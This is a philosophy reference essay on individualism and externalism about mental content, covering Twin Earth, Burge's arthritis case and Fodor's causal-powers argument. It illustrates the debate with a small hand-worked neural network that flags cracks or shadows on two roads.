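# Causal powers, individualism and the explanation of neural network behavior

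## What individualism says, and what it would mean for a neural network

Individualism holds that psychology should treat two mental states as different in kind only if the individuals who have them differ internally. If two people were identical molecule for molecule, an individualist psychology would have to put them in the same mental states, even if one lived in Ohio and the other on a distant planet. The philosopher Tyler Burge named the view in 1979, as Egan notes in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991), and he did so in order to attack it. Its best-known defender, Jerry Fodor, argued that sciences classify things by what they can bring about, and that this depends only on their inner structure. Burge and others defend anti-individualism, the view that some psychological kinds depend on an individual's surroundings or history. Much of the literature calls the two views "internalism"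 and "externalism".

The debate developed around people and animals, whose inner states are hard to observe. But engineers can look up every number inside an artificial neural network and duplicate the network exactly by copying a file. So one can ask whether explaining a network's behavior requires anything else once all the internal facts are known.

### Supervenience

Philosophers usually state individualism using the term supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, when two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the same size, weight and pattern of colors as the original, so those properties supervene on the microphysical ones. But the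 copy is still a forgery, so being an El Greco does not supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas.

The "cannot" in the definition matters. It would not be enough if all the duplicates anyone had come across happened to agree in their A-properties. Disagreement has to be impossible, either under the laws of nature or in some stricter sense. In the version that Jaegwon Kim worked out, S and W are families of properties and D is a collection of objects, and S supervenes on W when

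necessarily, for any x and y in D: if x and y share all their W-properties, then x and y share all their S-properties.

The formula leaves open whether things that differ in W can still agree in S, and most people who use the term mean to allow this. For example, two people could feel the same pain even if their brains differed in fine electrical detail.

Whether a property supervenes on W can depend on how much of the world W includes. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, uses the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink. Being a US dollar does not, because a flawless counterfeit has the same ink in the same places. Whether the bill is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where. Philosophers call supervenience local when a thing's intrinsic features are enough and global when the base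 has to include the wider world. Individualism is a claim of local supervenience. An anti-individualist can accept that mental states supervene on the physical world as a whole, so the dispute is not about whether minds are physical.

Bennett also warns that a supervenience claim describes a pattern without explaining why it holds. Anyone who asserts that psychological kinds supervene on what is inside the individual therefore needs an argument for it, and two thought experiments in the 1970s made such an argument look much harder to find.

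### Why ordinary content came to look broad

Both thought experiments concern content, which is how a mental state represents the world. The content of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature is that a certain substance has a certain property, and the belief is true if the substance has it. Most people would probably assume that content depends only on the believer. Descartes seems to have assumed this when he supposed that his perceptions and beliefs could be just as they were even if the world were nothing like them.

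Hilary Putnam's case, which he published in 1975, asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth molecule for molecule except that a different compound, XYZ, fills its lakes and falls as its rain. XYZ looks and tastes like water. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet knows the composition of the local liquid. Oscar, on Earth, uses the word "water", and so does his exact duplicate, Twin Oscar. Putnam argued that people use such a word for a natural kind, a kind whose members share some underlying nature, whether or not the speakers have discovered it. Oscar's word therefore refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, although the two men do not differ internally. Putnam was writing about words. Others, Burge among them, carried the point over to thought: Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar, who has never come across water, has no beliefs about it. (Human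 bodies are mostly water, so the twins could not really be exact duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) points out that Putnam's other examples, such as a switch of aluminum and molybdenum, avoid the problem.)

*Individualism and the Mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a case that does not depend on hidden chemistry. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh, and he gives up this belief when his doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then asks the reader to imagine a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, while everything about the patient stays the same, including his bodily history and the words he has heard.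 In that community the word does not mean arthritis. Burge concludes that the patient there has no beliefs about arthritis, and that what he expresses by "I have arthritis in the thigh" may well be true. The actual patient's belief is false, so the two beliefs must have different contents.

Contents that behave like this are broad, because they depend partly on the environment or history of the person who has them. Narrow content, if there is any, is content that any two internally identical individuals must share. Some philosophers deny that the thought experiments show that content is broad. Gabriel Segal finds it odd to credit someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh with the concept of arthritis. He would instead give the patient a concept of his own, which he has in both communities. Experimental philosophers have also found that people's intuitions about such cases differ,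 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. Segal's reply has some force against the arthritis case but less against Twin Earth, where Oscar has made no mistake about his own word. Most philosophers accepted that ordinary content is broad, and in 1991 Egan described externalism as the received view in semantics.

The thought experiments weaken individualism in psychology but don't refute it, because they concern how people ordinarily describe beliefs. A science may have reason to classify mental states differently. Fodor was willing to grant Burge's point about ordinary usage, but he insisted that psychology should depart from it.

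### Two ways to state the thesis

Burge defines individualism as the view that there is "no deep individuative relation" between an individual's being in mental states of certain kinds and the nature of the individual's physical or social environment (quoted in Wilson 1992, *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*). An individuative relation helps to make a state the kind of state it is. The word "deep" excludes the undisputed fact that surroundings cause mental states. An individualist can agree that a man has beliefs about arthritis because he grew up among people who talk about it, and add that the nature of the resulting state doesn't otherwise depend on where he got it. Burge's later formulation, quoted in Sawyer (2018), *Subjective Externalism*, makes the same point by describing representational mental kinds as "constitutively independent" of any relation to a wider reality.

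In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stephen Stich (1978) states individualism as a rule for theorists. He imagines a technology for building atom-for-atom replicas of people. His principle of psychological autonomy permits a psychological theory to explain behavior only by properties that a subject shares with all such replicas. In other words, explanatory properties must supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical properties.

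Restricting psychology to current, internal properties excludes states such as remembering and seeing. Remembering depends on the past: a man may remember watching the Watergate hearings on television, but a replica of him built last week only seems to remember them, because it was not there to watch. Seeing that Jones is falling depends partly on Jones, so it is not purely internal. Stich regarded such states as hybrids, each with a purely psychological part and something extra that is not needed to explain behavior. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, his belief explains the answer. He would write the same thing whether he knew it or had it from someone who was only guessing.

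Stich thought that the principle also excludes many ordinary beliefs from psychology. For example, he believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and says so if anyone asks. His newly built replica would give the same answer, but it would be wrong because it has never tasted wine. Stich argued that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief, so he and the replica have different beliefs, even though they share every property that psychology may use under the principle. Explanations in terms of beliefs and desires therefore conflict with the principle if, as is natural to assume, they work through laws about beliefs and desires.

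Burge's formula concerns the nature of mental states, while Stich's rule concerns which properties belong in an explanatory theory. One can therefore agree with Burge about what the arthritis patient believes and still hold to Stich's rule, but one must then either keep such beliefs out of the science or find narrow contents to replace them in its explanations. Wilson thinks it most plausible to take individualism as a constraint on classification and explanation in a scientific psychology, and "individualism" has that sense from here on. Under this constraint, a psychologist may not put internally identical individuals under different kinds, but she may put internally different ones under the same kind.

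Individualism is a stronger claim than the one nearly everybody accepts, that causes act locally. A crack in the pavement can make a pedestrian step over it only by way of the light that reaches her eyes and what then happens in her nervous system. It doesn't follow that psychology should look no further than her nervous system, because local causation is about the route from cause to effect, while individualism is about how to sort the things along that route. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on narrow content, Burge holds that local causation is entirely compatible with sorting states by their relations to the environment.

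Egan's example of two answering machines shows that one needs a further premise to get from local causes to sameness of kind. A company builds two physically identical machines. One, for the singles market, answers calls with "I love you. Please leave a message." The other, for the Isle of View Hotel, answers with the hotel's name, which sounds the same as "I love you". The causes in both machines are local and run through the same circuits. A linguist still counts two messages, with different grammar and different meanings, because the machines are used in different settings. The example does not refute individualism about the states inside the machines, and Egan does not claim that it does.

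### Weights, activations and outputs

An artificial neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed factors called weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations feed into further units until the last ones give the output, which might be a label, a word or a yes-or-no signal.

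Engineers normally set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them one by one. A program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. Once training stops, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. For a given input, the weights and the wiring determine the activations. They also determine the output, unless the designers have added a random choice at the end, as they often do in chatbots.

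Stich's principle applies quite directly to a neural network. The weights, wiring and present activations correspond to the organism's current internal state. Training matters only through the weights it produced, much as a person's past matters, on Stich's view, only through its traces in the present body. Replicas of a person are hypothetical, but a network can be replicated by loading the same file onto two identical circuit boards.

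The following example is this reference's own, and it adapts a case of Burge's. After the arthritis paper Burge extended his argument to perception, with a thought experiment about whether what someone sees on a sidewalk is a crack or a thin shadow. Here the perceiver is a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes in three neighboring pixels from a camera that points at a road, with brightness *a*, *b* and *c* between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes a single activation:

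h = max(0, (a + c)/2 − b − 0.2)

The network raises a flag when h is greater than 0.1. Its weights are 0.5 for *a*, −1 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, its constant is −0.2, and "max(0, …)" turns negative totals into zero. The network therefore subtracts the brightness of the middle pixel, and a further 0.2, from the average brightness of the two outer pixels.

The input (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) is a dark middle pixel between two bright ones. The outer pixels average 0.9, and 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is above 0.1, so the flag goes up. For (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), an evenly bright patch of road, the total is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.2, which the rule turns into 0, so the flag stays down. In general, the flag goes up exactly when the middle pixel is darker than the average of its neighbors by more than 0.3. The three weights add up to zero, so brightening all three pixels by the same amount doesn't change h.

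Two copies of the network run on identical hardware. A repair crew installs copy A on a road where thin dark lines are mostly cracks, and surveyors install copy B on a road where they are mostly shadows. Most of A's flags therefore fall on cracks and most of B's on shadows. The crew takes a flag as a sign of a crack, and the surveyors take it as a sign of a shadow. An engineer chose the weights by hand, so neither copy has a training history that might tie it to either road. If a crack and a shadow produce the same three input numbers, each copy responds to them in the same way.

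Given the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.9), both copies compute 0.4 and raise their flags. An individualist will count the two activations as the same kind of state. An anti-individualist who reasons as Burge did can reply that copy A's activation represents a crack and copy B's represents a shadow. If so, copy B makes a mistake when it flags a real crack on the surveyors' road, while copy A would be right to flag the same crack. One can see the disagreement without believing that a single unit and three pixels make up a mind. The two sides agree on every weight, activation and flag, but disagree about whether the copies share all the states that a science of their behavior should recognize.

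## Fodor's argument from causal powers

Fodor set out his argument for individualism in the second chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), a book he wrote to defend ordinary explanations of behavior by beliefs and desires. He thought that their collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", but he also argued in the book that science cannot sort beliefs as ordinary people do. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) explain how these positions fit together in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book. Critics of ordinary psychology had argued that beliefs, as people usually classify them, do not supervene on brain states, and that any state a scientific psychology can use must do so. Most philosophers who disliked the conclusion attacked one claim or the other. Fodor granted the first claim, at least for the sake of argument, and defended the second. He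 thought that psychologists could redraw the boundaries between beliefs and still explain behavior by states that represent the world.

### From causal explanation to causal powers

The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists try to explain things causally.
2. To do so, they must sort things by their causal powers, that is, by what those things can bring about.
3. A thing's causal powers supervene on its local microstructure, which for a mental state means the structure of the brain.
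4. So a scientific psychology must put two people's mental states under the same kinds whenever their brains are physically the same.

Fodor called step 2 his "methodological point" and step 3 his "metaphysical point". In the wording that Egan quotes, "categorization in science is characteristically taxonomy by causal powers", and "causal powers supervene on local micro-structure". Fodor inferred step 2 from step 1 on the grounds that explaining an event causally means bringing it under a generalization about what causes what, and such generalizations cover things because of their causal properties. Scientists therefore need categories that group things with the same causal properties and separate things with different ones. On Fodor's definition, two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow.

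All four steps apply to the two road networks. An engineer who explains a flag causally will cite the three pixel values, the activation of 0.4 that they produced and the threshold of 0.1 that it passed. If she sorts activations by what they can cause, she will group everything above 0.1 together, because all of those activations raise the flag. She can compare the two copies by imagining that they trade places. Copy A would flag mostly shadows on the surveyors' road, and copy B would flag mostly cracks on the crew's road, so each would do what the other does now. The copies have the same causal powers because they have the same weights and wiring, so an activation of 0.4 is the same kind of state in both, whatever lies on the road.

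Wilson denies that step 2 follows from step 1. A thing's powers concern what it can do, but its causal properties may also include where it came from. His example is the victims of the Hiroshima bombing. Someone belongs to this group because of her own past or her parents' past, not because of anything she can do. Yet her membership helps explain facts about her present health, such as a cancer. So a causal explanation can sort people by something other than their causal powers.

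Wilson also notes that Fodor's side could reply by treating sorting by history as a first pass. Suppose the victims who develop a certain cancer all carry the same damaged gene. Doctors can then re-sort people by the gene, which produces the cancer, and drop the historical category. Newtonian physicists similarly broke weight down into mass, which belongs to the object itself, and the gravitational force acting on it. But on this reply, step 2 no longer follows from the idea of causal explanation alone. It depends on the claim that scientists who start with historical or relational categories will revise them in favor of internal ones, and Wilson considers that claim controversial.

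Egan thinks an anti-individualist can accept step 2, because nobody can apply it without first deciding when two effects count as the same. Only step 3 rules out mental kinds that depend on a person's surroundings, and Egan argues that it is false. Fundamental particles, for example, presumably have no microstructure for their powers to supervene on, and geologists and biologists often classify things by their origins. The point about particles probably matters less, because in Wilson's reconstruction of the argument causal powers depend on a thing's intrinsic physical properties, and an electron has a charge and a mass even if it has no parts.

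Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, finds a gap in Fodor's argument for step 3. Fodor used "individualism" to mean only that psychologists should sort states by their causal powers, which is a weaker claim than local supervenience. He accepted that a relational property such as being a planet can affect what a thing does. He then argued that certain relational properties, like belonging to someone whose puddles contain XYZ, make no difference to a mental state's powers. Crawford agrees about those, but step 3 requires that no relational property of a mental state affect its powers, and ruling out a few examples does not establish that.

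If the argument works, psychologists need narrow contents. Fodor proposed to define the narrow content of a thought as a mathematical function that takes a context and gives a broad content. The thought that Oscar and Twin Oscar both express with "Water is wet" has a single narrow content, a function that gives the content that H2O is wet for Earth and the content that XYZ is wet for Twin Earth. Similarly, the narrow content of the 0.4 activation would be a function that gives "crack" for the crew's road and "shadow" for the surveyors' road. Fodor worried that nobody could put narrow contents into words. Jones and colleagues think this is easy to fix by introducing a bracketed phrase, "believes that [water is wet]", and stipulating that it applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their duplicates. They are more troubled that Fodor required the states of a vindicated commonsense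 psychology to be open to evaluation, as beliefs are when people call them true or false, because a function of this sort is neither true nor false without a context.

### Heads, tails and crazy mechanisms

Fodor supported the argument with an analogy in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when his dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. By turning the dime over, he can change every particle from one kind to the other. He thought it would be "mad" for physicists to use these kinds in their explanations, because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can do. In his view, psychologists would make the same mistake if they classified Oscar's and Twin Oscar's mental states as different kinds because the liquid in their lakes differs.

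The same example can be applied to the road networks. Suppose every activation is an H-activation while a coin on the engineer's desk is heads up. When she flips the coin over, every activation in both copies changes its kind, but neither copy's flags change as a result. On Fodor's view, saying that copy A's activation represents a crack and copy B's a shadow also classifies activations by a relation that makes no difference to their causal powers, in this case a relation to roads instead of a coin.

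He also argued that anti-individualists would have to believe in "crazy causal mechanisms". Suppose the different liquids give the twins' mental states different causal powers. The environment can affect a person's mind only by affecting her body, and the twins' bodies are the same. So the liquids would have to act on the twins' minds by a route that bypasses their nervous systems, and there is no such route. Jones and colleagues remark that Fodor presented this as a metaphysical argument and then described its central premise as a contingent fact about "how God made the world". For the road networks, one can check the premise by looking at the circuit. The only information about the road that enters the network is three numbers from the camera. If cracks gave copy A's activation a power that copy B's lacked, they would have to do so without changing any of those numbers.

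Egan replies that Fodor has misconstrued his opponents. They claim that the different liquids are relevant to how a psychologist should classify the twins' mental states, not that the liquids cause those states to differ. When a legislature moves a county line, a farmhouse can end up in another county without any physical change to the house. Similarly, someone can say that copy A's activation represents a crack without thinking that cracks affect the activation except through the light that reaches the camera.

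Egan adds that Fodor's worry confuses particular events with kinds. Causation relates particular events, such as one activation and the flag that follows it, while supervenience relates kinds. For a desire to cause a movement, some mechanism must connect that particular desire with that particular movement. It is enough that the desire is physically realized as a brain state, and it does not have to belong to a kind that all physical duplicates share.

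I think this fully answers the charge of magic, but it does not show that the classification is worth making. Moving the county line changes who collects the property tax on the farmhouse, but not whether the farmhouse will survive a storm.

### What counts as the same behavior

Another objection denies that the duplicates' states have the same effects. When Oscar is thirsty, he asks for water. Twin Oscar makes the same sounds, but he is asking for XYZ. Their bodily movements match, but people usually describe behavior as asking for something or refusing it, and seldom as a pattern of movements. If the two men do different things, then their desires have different effects and so, by Fodor's own standard, different causal powers. Jones and colleagues give a version based on truth. Suppose that XYZ boils at 101 °C. If someone asks the two men at what temperature water boils, both will answer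 "Water boils at 100 °C", but only Oscar's answer will be true. Egan points out that the objector cannot say that the behaviors differ because different intentions produced them, since whether the twins' mental states differ is the point in dispute, so the difference has to come from the setting. For the road networks, the objector would say that copy A reports cracks and copy B reports shadows.

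Fodor replied that this objection also applies to the twins' brain states, which also lead them to make those sounds. If the sounds count as different behavior, the brain states have different effects, and neurologists would have to classify them as different kinds. Fodor called this "grotesque", because the chemistry of the local lakes has no bearing on what kind of brain state someone is in. Likewise, if the two flags counted as different behavior, an electrical engineer would have to classify identical voltages on two identical circuit boards as different kinds.

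Jones and colleagues are largely unpersuaded by this. Oscar's brain state causes him to utter a sentence, and in uttering it he says something true, but it is far from obvious that the brain state causes him to say something true. They share Fodor's intuition that the twins' brain states are of the same kind, but note that he gave no argument for it.

Egan answers Fodor by applying his reasoning to her two answering machines, one that says "I love you" to callers and one that gives the name of the Isle of View Hotel. If the messages are different, then the physical states that cause them must have different causal powers and belong to different kinds. But the machines are physically identical, so the messages must be the same. This reasoning must be flawed, because a linguist can distinguish the messages while a physicist classes the machines together, and neither is mistaken.

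The mistake in the argument is inferring different kinds of cause from different kinds of effect. That inference is valid only if kinds of message supervene on kinds of physical state, and they don't. Fodor's reply relies on the same inference, so he has to assume that kinds of behavior supervene on kinds of brain state. His opponents deny this, because they think the same kind of brain state can lead to a request for water on Earth and a request for XYZ on Twin Earth.

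But Egan thinks that the objection Fodor was answering is no better. Anyone who concludes that the twins' desires differ because their requests differ has assumed that kinds of behavior supervene on kinds of mental state. If a difference in setting can make two messages different, it can also make two requests different, even when the same desire produces both. So even if copy A reports cracks and copy B reports shadows, it doesn't follow that their activations are of different kinds. Twelve years later, Crawford suggests that Fodor and Burge may have been begging the question against each other.

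Fodor may also have been wrong to concede that ordinary explanations distinguish the twins. Egan calls this concession "rash" and cites two cases from the philosopher Brian Loar. In one, somebody finds a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough", and does not know whether the diarist lived on Earth or on Twin Earth. He can still explain why she stayed ashore by saying that she believed the water was rough and that one should not swim in rough water. If someone objects that she may never have come across water, he can refer instead to the liquid that fills the lakes and oceans where she lived, and the explanation is just as good. Egan finds it correct and complete, and thinks that psychologists would lose a generalization if they gave different explanations for Earth and Twin Earth.

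Loar's other case concerns Paul, who believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears of a disease called *arthrite* and, not realizing that this is the French word for arthritis, comes to believe that he has *arthrite* in his ankles too. The report "Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" covers both beliefs. But Paul also believes, in English, that he should take aspirin if he has arthritis in his ankles, and only his English belief about his ankles will combine with this one to make him take aspirin. Paul thus gets a single report for two beliefs that work differently, whereas the diarist and her twin would get different reports although one explanation fits both. Egan does not commit herself to Loar's theory, and concludes only that one should not assume, without further argument, that mental states have the features of the sentences people use to report them.

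Suppose that a maintenance log for the road-inspection networks records the pixel values, the activation and the flag, but not the road. An engineer can use the log to explain why the flag went up and to work out which other inputs would raise it, but she cannot tell whether a repair is needed. Her explanation of the network's behavior has a gap if that behavior is reporting a crack, but not if it is raising a flag.

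### Why the coin explains nothing

Fodor's other reply to the objection extends the coin analogy. Someone who believed in H-particles could defend them by saying that H-particles cause H-interactions and T-particles cause T-interactions, so the two kinds have different causal powers. That is plainly a cheat, and Fodor thought it was also a cheat to argue that the twins' desires differ because one man asks for water and the other for XYZ. Jones and colleagues declined to summarize the pages in which he develops this reply because they did not understand them, and they report that Fodor had since admitted he was not always sure how the arguments worked.

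Egan agrees with Fodor that both arguments are incomplete. On her account, anti-individualists need a reason to count the twins' behavior as different, and a reason to explain this difference by a difference between the twins' mental states, since the difference between their surroundings might explain it just as well. A defender of H-particles needs the same two reasons for H-interactions. Neither has offered the second. But if Burge is right that people already describe behavior by its setting, anti-individualists can at least appeal to an established practice, whereas nobody would talk of H-interactions except to save the theory.

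Fodor objected that the distinction between H- and T-particles has nothing to do with causal powers. Egan thinks the problem is that a physicist who adopts these kinds gains a new way to describe things but can explain nothing that she could not explain before. Egan sees nothing wrong in principle with classifying particles by their relation to something else, even a coin. A psychology that classified mental states by their surroundings should also be rejected if it had the same fault, but one would have to examine that psychology to find out. Egan denies that any general principle about science could establish the fault in advance.

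By this standard, the roads at first look more useful than the coin. If a foreman knows that copy A's activations represent cracks, he can expect most of its flags to be worth a visit, which he could never learn from the coin. But he could also work this out from the activations themselves if he knew that most thin dark lines on that road are cracks. Calling the activation a crack representation puts this fact about the road into the name of the state. An individualist can state the fact separately and make all the same predictions.

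## Two tests for a difference in causal power

To sort things by their causal powers, a scientist must be able to tell whether two things have the same ones. Watching what each does is not enough, because two people with equally strong arms will get different results if one of them is pulling at a chair bolted to the floor. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor wrote that two people's biceps have the same causal powers if, for any object and any context, one of them can lift the object in that context whenever the other can. The cross-context test therefore compares causal powers across contexts, not within them, by asking what each thing would do in the same circumstances.

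A key keeps its power to open locks of a certain shape for as long as nobody alters the key, but it loses its power to open a particular front door when the owner changes the lock. Wilson (1993), in *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism*, takes this example from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, and calls the first power intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Two identical keys have the same causal powers by Fodor's test even if only one opens anybody's door, because each would open any lock that the other opens.

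Fodor needed a test that broad contents would fail and being a planet would pass. If broad contents passed, psychologists would have a reason to sort Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts differently. In *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991), he wrote that sorting by relational properties is "ubiquitous in the sciences" and gave being a planet as one example. A planet has to orbit a star, so one of two molecularly identical chunks of rock could be a planet while the other was not. Baker (1994) argues in *Content and Context* that no version of the test gives both results.

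### Planets and quiz shows

Fodor never stated the test exactly, and Crawford notes that his wordings are not equivalent. Baker finds three readings in them and uses two pairs of duplicates as test cases.

The first pair consists of two rocks. One is a planet revolving around a star. The other also moves in an ellipse, at least for a while, but only because of how matter happens to be distributed through the universe, so it is not a planet.

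The other pair, Ann and Bea, are contestants on quiz shows. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and the less valuable nephrite. Ann speaks English, but in Bea's community the word that sounds like "jade" applies only to jadeite. Neither woman buys jewelry or knows that there are two such stones, and they are physical duplicates until the end of the show. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is, and each woman answers, "The stone is jade." Ann wins and Bea loses. Ann's belief is true if the stone is jadeite or nephrite, and Bea's only if it is jadeite, so their beliefs differ in broad content.

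On the simplest test, two things have the same causal powers if each would have had all the same effects in the other's place. If the second rock were put where the planet was, it would orbit the star and so become a planet. Being a planet therefore makes no difference to causal powers. Baker concludes that no relational property could make a difference to causal powers on this test, because the test in effect requires them to be nonrelational.

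This seems right about planets but too hasty about beliefs. A rock becomes a planet by arriving in the right place, but Ann does not acquire Bea's concept by taking Bea's place. If Ann keeps the content of her belief after the swap, as Baker assumes later in the same paper, then she says something true about a stone that Bea said something false about. The swap therefore shows a difference between them if we count what they assert, but not if we count only the sounds they make.

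A footnote of Fodor's suggests another reading, on which we ask whether the first thing would have had the same effects as the second if it had interacted with the same things. Gravitational pull is presumably an interaction, so if the second rock had interacted with everything the planet did, it would have been going around the star. Being a planet therefore fails this test too. Broad content passes it in a case of Baker's. She supposes that neither Ann nor Bea has ever come across jadeite or nephrite, and that they learned the word from teachers who had not either. The teachers could even be duplicates of each other. Ann and Bea have then interacted with the same kinds of things, but they belong to different communities, and their beliefs still differ.

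The biceps example suggests a third reading, on which two things have the same causal powers if there is no context in which one has an effect that the other would lack. Baker imagines an international Quiz Show Olympics, where translators work out what each contestant is saying. Ann's answer wins there and Bea's loses, in the same hall and in front of the same judges, so broad content passes this test. Baker does not go back to the rocks, but the reasoning about the swap seems to apply here too, because any context that makes one of them a planet would also make the other a planet.

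Using translators seems like cheating, because if the contestants are to differ only in what their beliefs are about, the judges should have nothing else to go on. Paul Boghossian raised an objection of this sort with Baker. Baker replies that the objection depends on what "winning" means. If a winning answer is a correct one, whether or not anybody notices, then Ann's answer still wins in Bea's studio, although she doesn't get the prize. If a winning answer is one that the judges accept as correct, then there must be some means of detecting what an answer means, and Fodor himself allowed that one could build a detector for any contingent property.

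Fodor had already conceded part of this. In the 1991 paper he observed that, wherever he and his twin speak, he requests water and his twin requests twin-water. Their behaviors therefore "remain relevantly different under these intentional descriptions", that is, under descriptions of what the behavior is about or aims at. He called this remaining difference "the challenge to individualism and local supervenience" and devised a second test to deal with it.

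The rocks make a separate difficulty for step 3 of his argument, on which causal powers supervene on local microstructure. Baker draws three claims from Fodor's writings:

1. Things that differ in their causal powers must differ in their local microstructure.
2. Anything that is a planet differs in its causal powers from anything that is not.
3. Two things could have the same local microstructure although only one of them is a planet.

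The claims cannot all be true, because the first two imply that a planet must differ in microstructure from everything that is not a planet, which contradicts the last. Fodor wrote to Baker that he was not guilty of an earlier version of the inconsistency, but he did not say which claim he would give up. Baker recommends giving up the first.

Fodor might instead restrict that claim to mental causal powers, on the grounds that psychological laws work only through neurological mechanisms, which do supervene on what is in the head. Baker replies that a mechanism doesn't generally determine what process it carries out. For example, the mechanism that lets a cash machine pay her from her checking account could also hand an employer green slips of paper whose numbers show which employees to lay off.

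Crawford thinks that critics such as Baker have applied the cross-context test too literally and missed its point. In his view, the result depends on which relational property one asks about. If the Earth orbited an exact twin of the Sun, it would still move in an ellipse, so being a planet of this particular star makes no difference to its causal powers. Being a planet does, since a rock floating freely in space would not move that way. In another example, Roxanne, a devotee of Elvis Presley, asks Elvis for his autograph. She would also have asked a twin of Elvis or a good impersonator, but not Elvis in disguise. So a psychological law could mention her seeing someone who looks like Elvis, which is still a relation to the world outside her, but not her seeing Elvis himself.

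Crawford agrees with Fodor that Oscar and Twin Oscar belong to the same psychological kind, but he reaches this result without step 3. He groups them together because both drink whatever looks like water when they are thirsty, as do people who have no duplicates. His distinction between the two astronomical properties is more useful than any of the three readings, but it depends on already knowing which effects the science is about. He counts moving in an ellipse as the relevant effect, and orbiting the Sun as something an astronomer explains by applying a general law to a particular star. An anti-individualist will say that asking for water is more like moving in an ellipse than like orbiting the Sun.

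### The no-conceptual-connection test

Fodor's second test concerns the link between a difference in causes and a difference in effects. He set it out with a schema for two causes, C1 and C2, and their effects, E1 and E2:

- C1 has the property CP1, where C2 has CP2.
- E1 has the property EP1, where E2 has EP2.
- If C1 had had CP2 instead, E1 would have had EP2, and if C2 had had CP1 instead, E2 would have had EP1.

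According to the last line, the difference between the causes is responsible for the difference between the effects. Fodor held that the difference between the causes is a difference in causal power only if, in addition, the connection between the two differences is not a conceptual truth. A conceptual truth follows from the concepts alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" does.

He applied this to people who drill wells. Oscar's thoughts are about water and lead him to drill for water, while Twin Oscar's are about twin-water and lead him to drill for twin-water. The case fits the schema, because if Oscar's thoughts had been about twin-water, he would have been drilling for twin-water. But nobody had to investigate drilling to find this out, because drilling counts as drilling for water when thoughts about water guide it. The link is therefore conceptual, and the two kinds of thought are not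 different causal powers.

Stephen Stich found a way around the condition. Suppose water is President Bush's favorite drink. We can then describe Oscar's thoughts as being about Bush's favorite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favorite drink lead to water-drilling, since Bush might have preferred something else. Redescribing the thoughts would therefore turn a difference that Fodor wanted to exclude into a difference in causal power.

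Fodor responded by excluding a further kind of conceptual truth. Let B be any property that water-behaviors have, such as being concerned with Bush's favorite drink. He took it to be conceptually necessary that if his thoughts are water-thoughts, then his behaviors have B. He then supposed that thinking about topology gives people headaches. Headaches are painful, so someone who thinks about topology will be in a painful state. But this is not conceptually necessary, because topology might have given nobody a headache. So thinking about topology can still be a causal power.

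Fodor did not write out the amended condition, so Baker reconstructs it. Two cause-properties CP1 and CP2 are different causal powers only if neither of the following is a conceptual truth:

(i) causes that differ in that one has CP1 and the other has CP2 have effects that differ in that one has EP1 and the other has EP2;

(ii) if B is a property that events with EP1 have, then if C1 has CP1, E1 has B.

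### Does the second test exclude broad contents?

Baker returns to the quiz show. CP1 is Ann's believing that the stone is jadeite or nephrite, and CP2 is Bea's believing that it is jadeite. The effects are two utterances that sound the same, but Ann's has the property of being a winning answer (EP1) and Bea's that of being a losing one (EP2). If Ann's belief had had the content of Bea's, her answer would have lost, so the case fits the schema. But what a belief is about has no conceptual connection to winning, since neither answer would have won or lost anything if the women had been asked the same question at a bus stop. Baker concludes that broad contents pass the second test.

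She adds that winning has effects of its own. One audience cheers and the other groans, and Ann can retire while Bea returns to a dreary job. One objection is that psychologists don't study winning answers. Baker replies that some may, for instance those treating a child who gives wrong answers although he seems to know better. In any case, Fodor's condition covers causal powers in general, not just psychological ones.

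The example shows that an effect can depend on broad content without a conceptual link to it, but it is less clear that the example meets both of Fodor's demands at once. In the original story, Ann wins partly because her host speaks English. If someone exchanged the contestants without telling the hosts, Ann's answer would lose and Bea's would win, at least in the sense of "winning" that brings a prize. Baker needs the Olympic translators so that the same belief wins the prize in either studio, and the translators have to find out where each contestant comes from.

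Christensen (1992), in *Causal powers and conceptual connections*, argues more generally that Fodor relies on inconsistent interpretations of his condition, and that no consistent interpretation yields the results Fodor claimed for it. Stich's case shows how easily the interpretation can shift. Whether a connection is conceptual depends on how one describes the properties, and every cause has some description that mentions its effect. For example, the striking of a match can be described as the event that lit the match. It is a conceptual truth that the event that lit the match lit it, but striking a match still has the power to light it.

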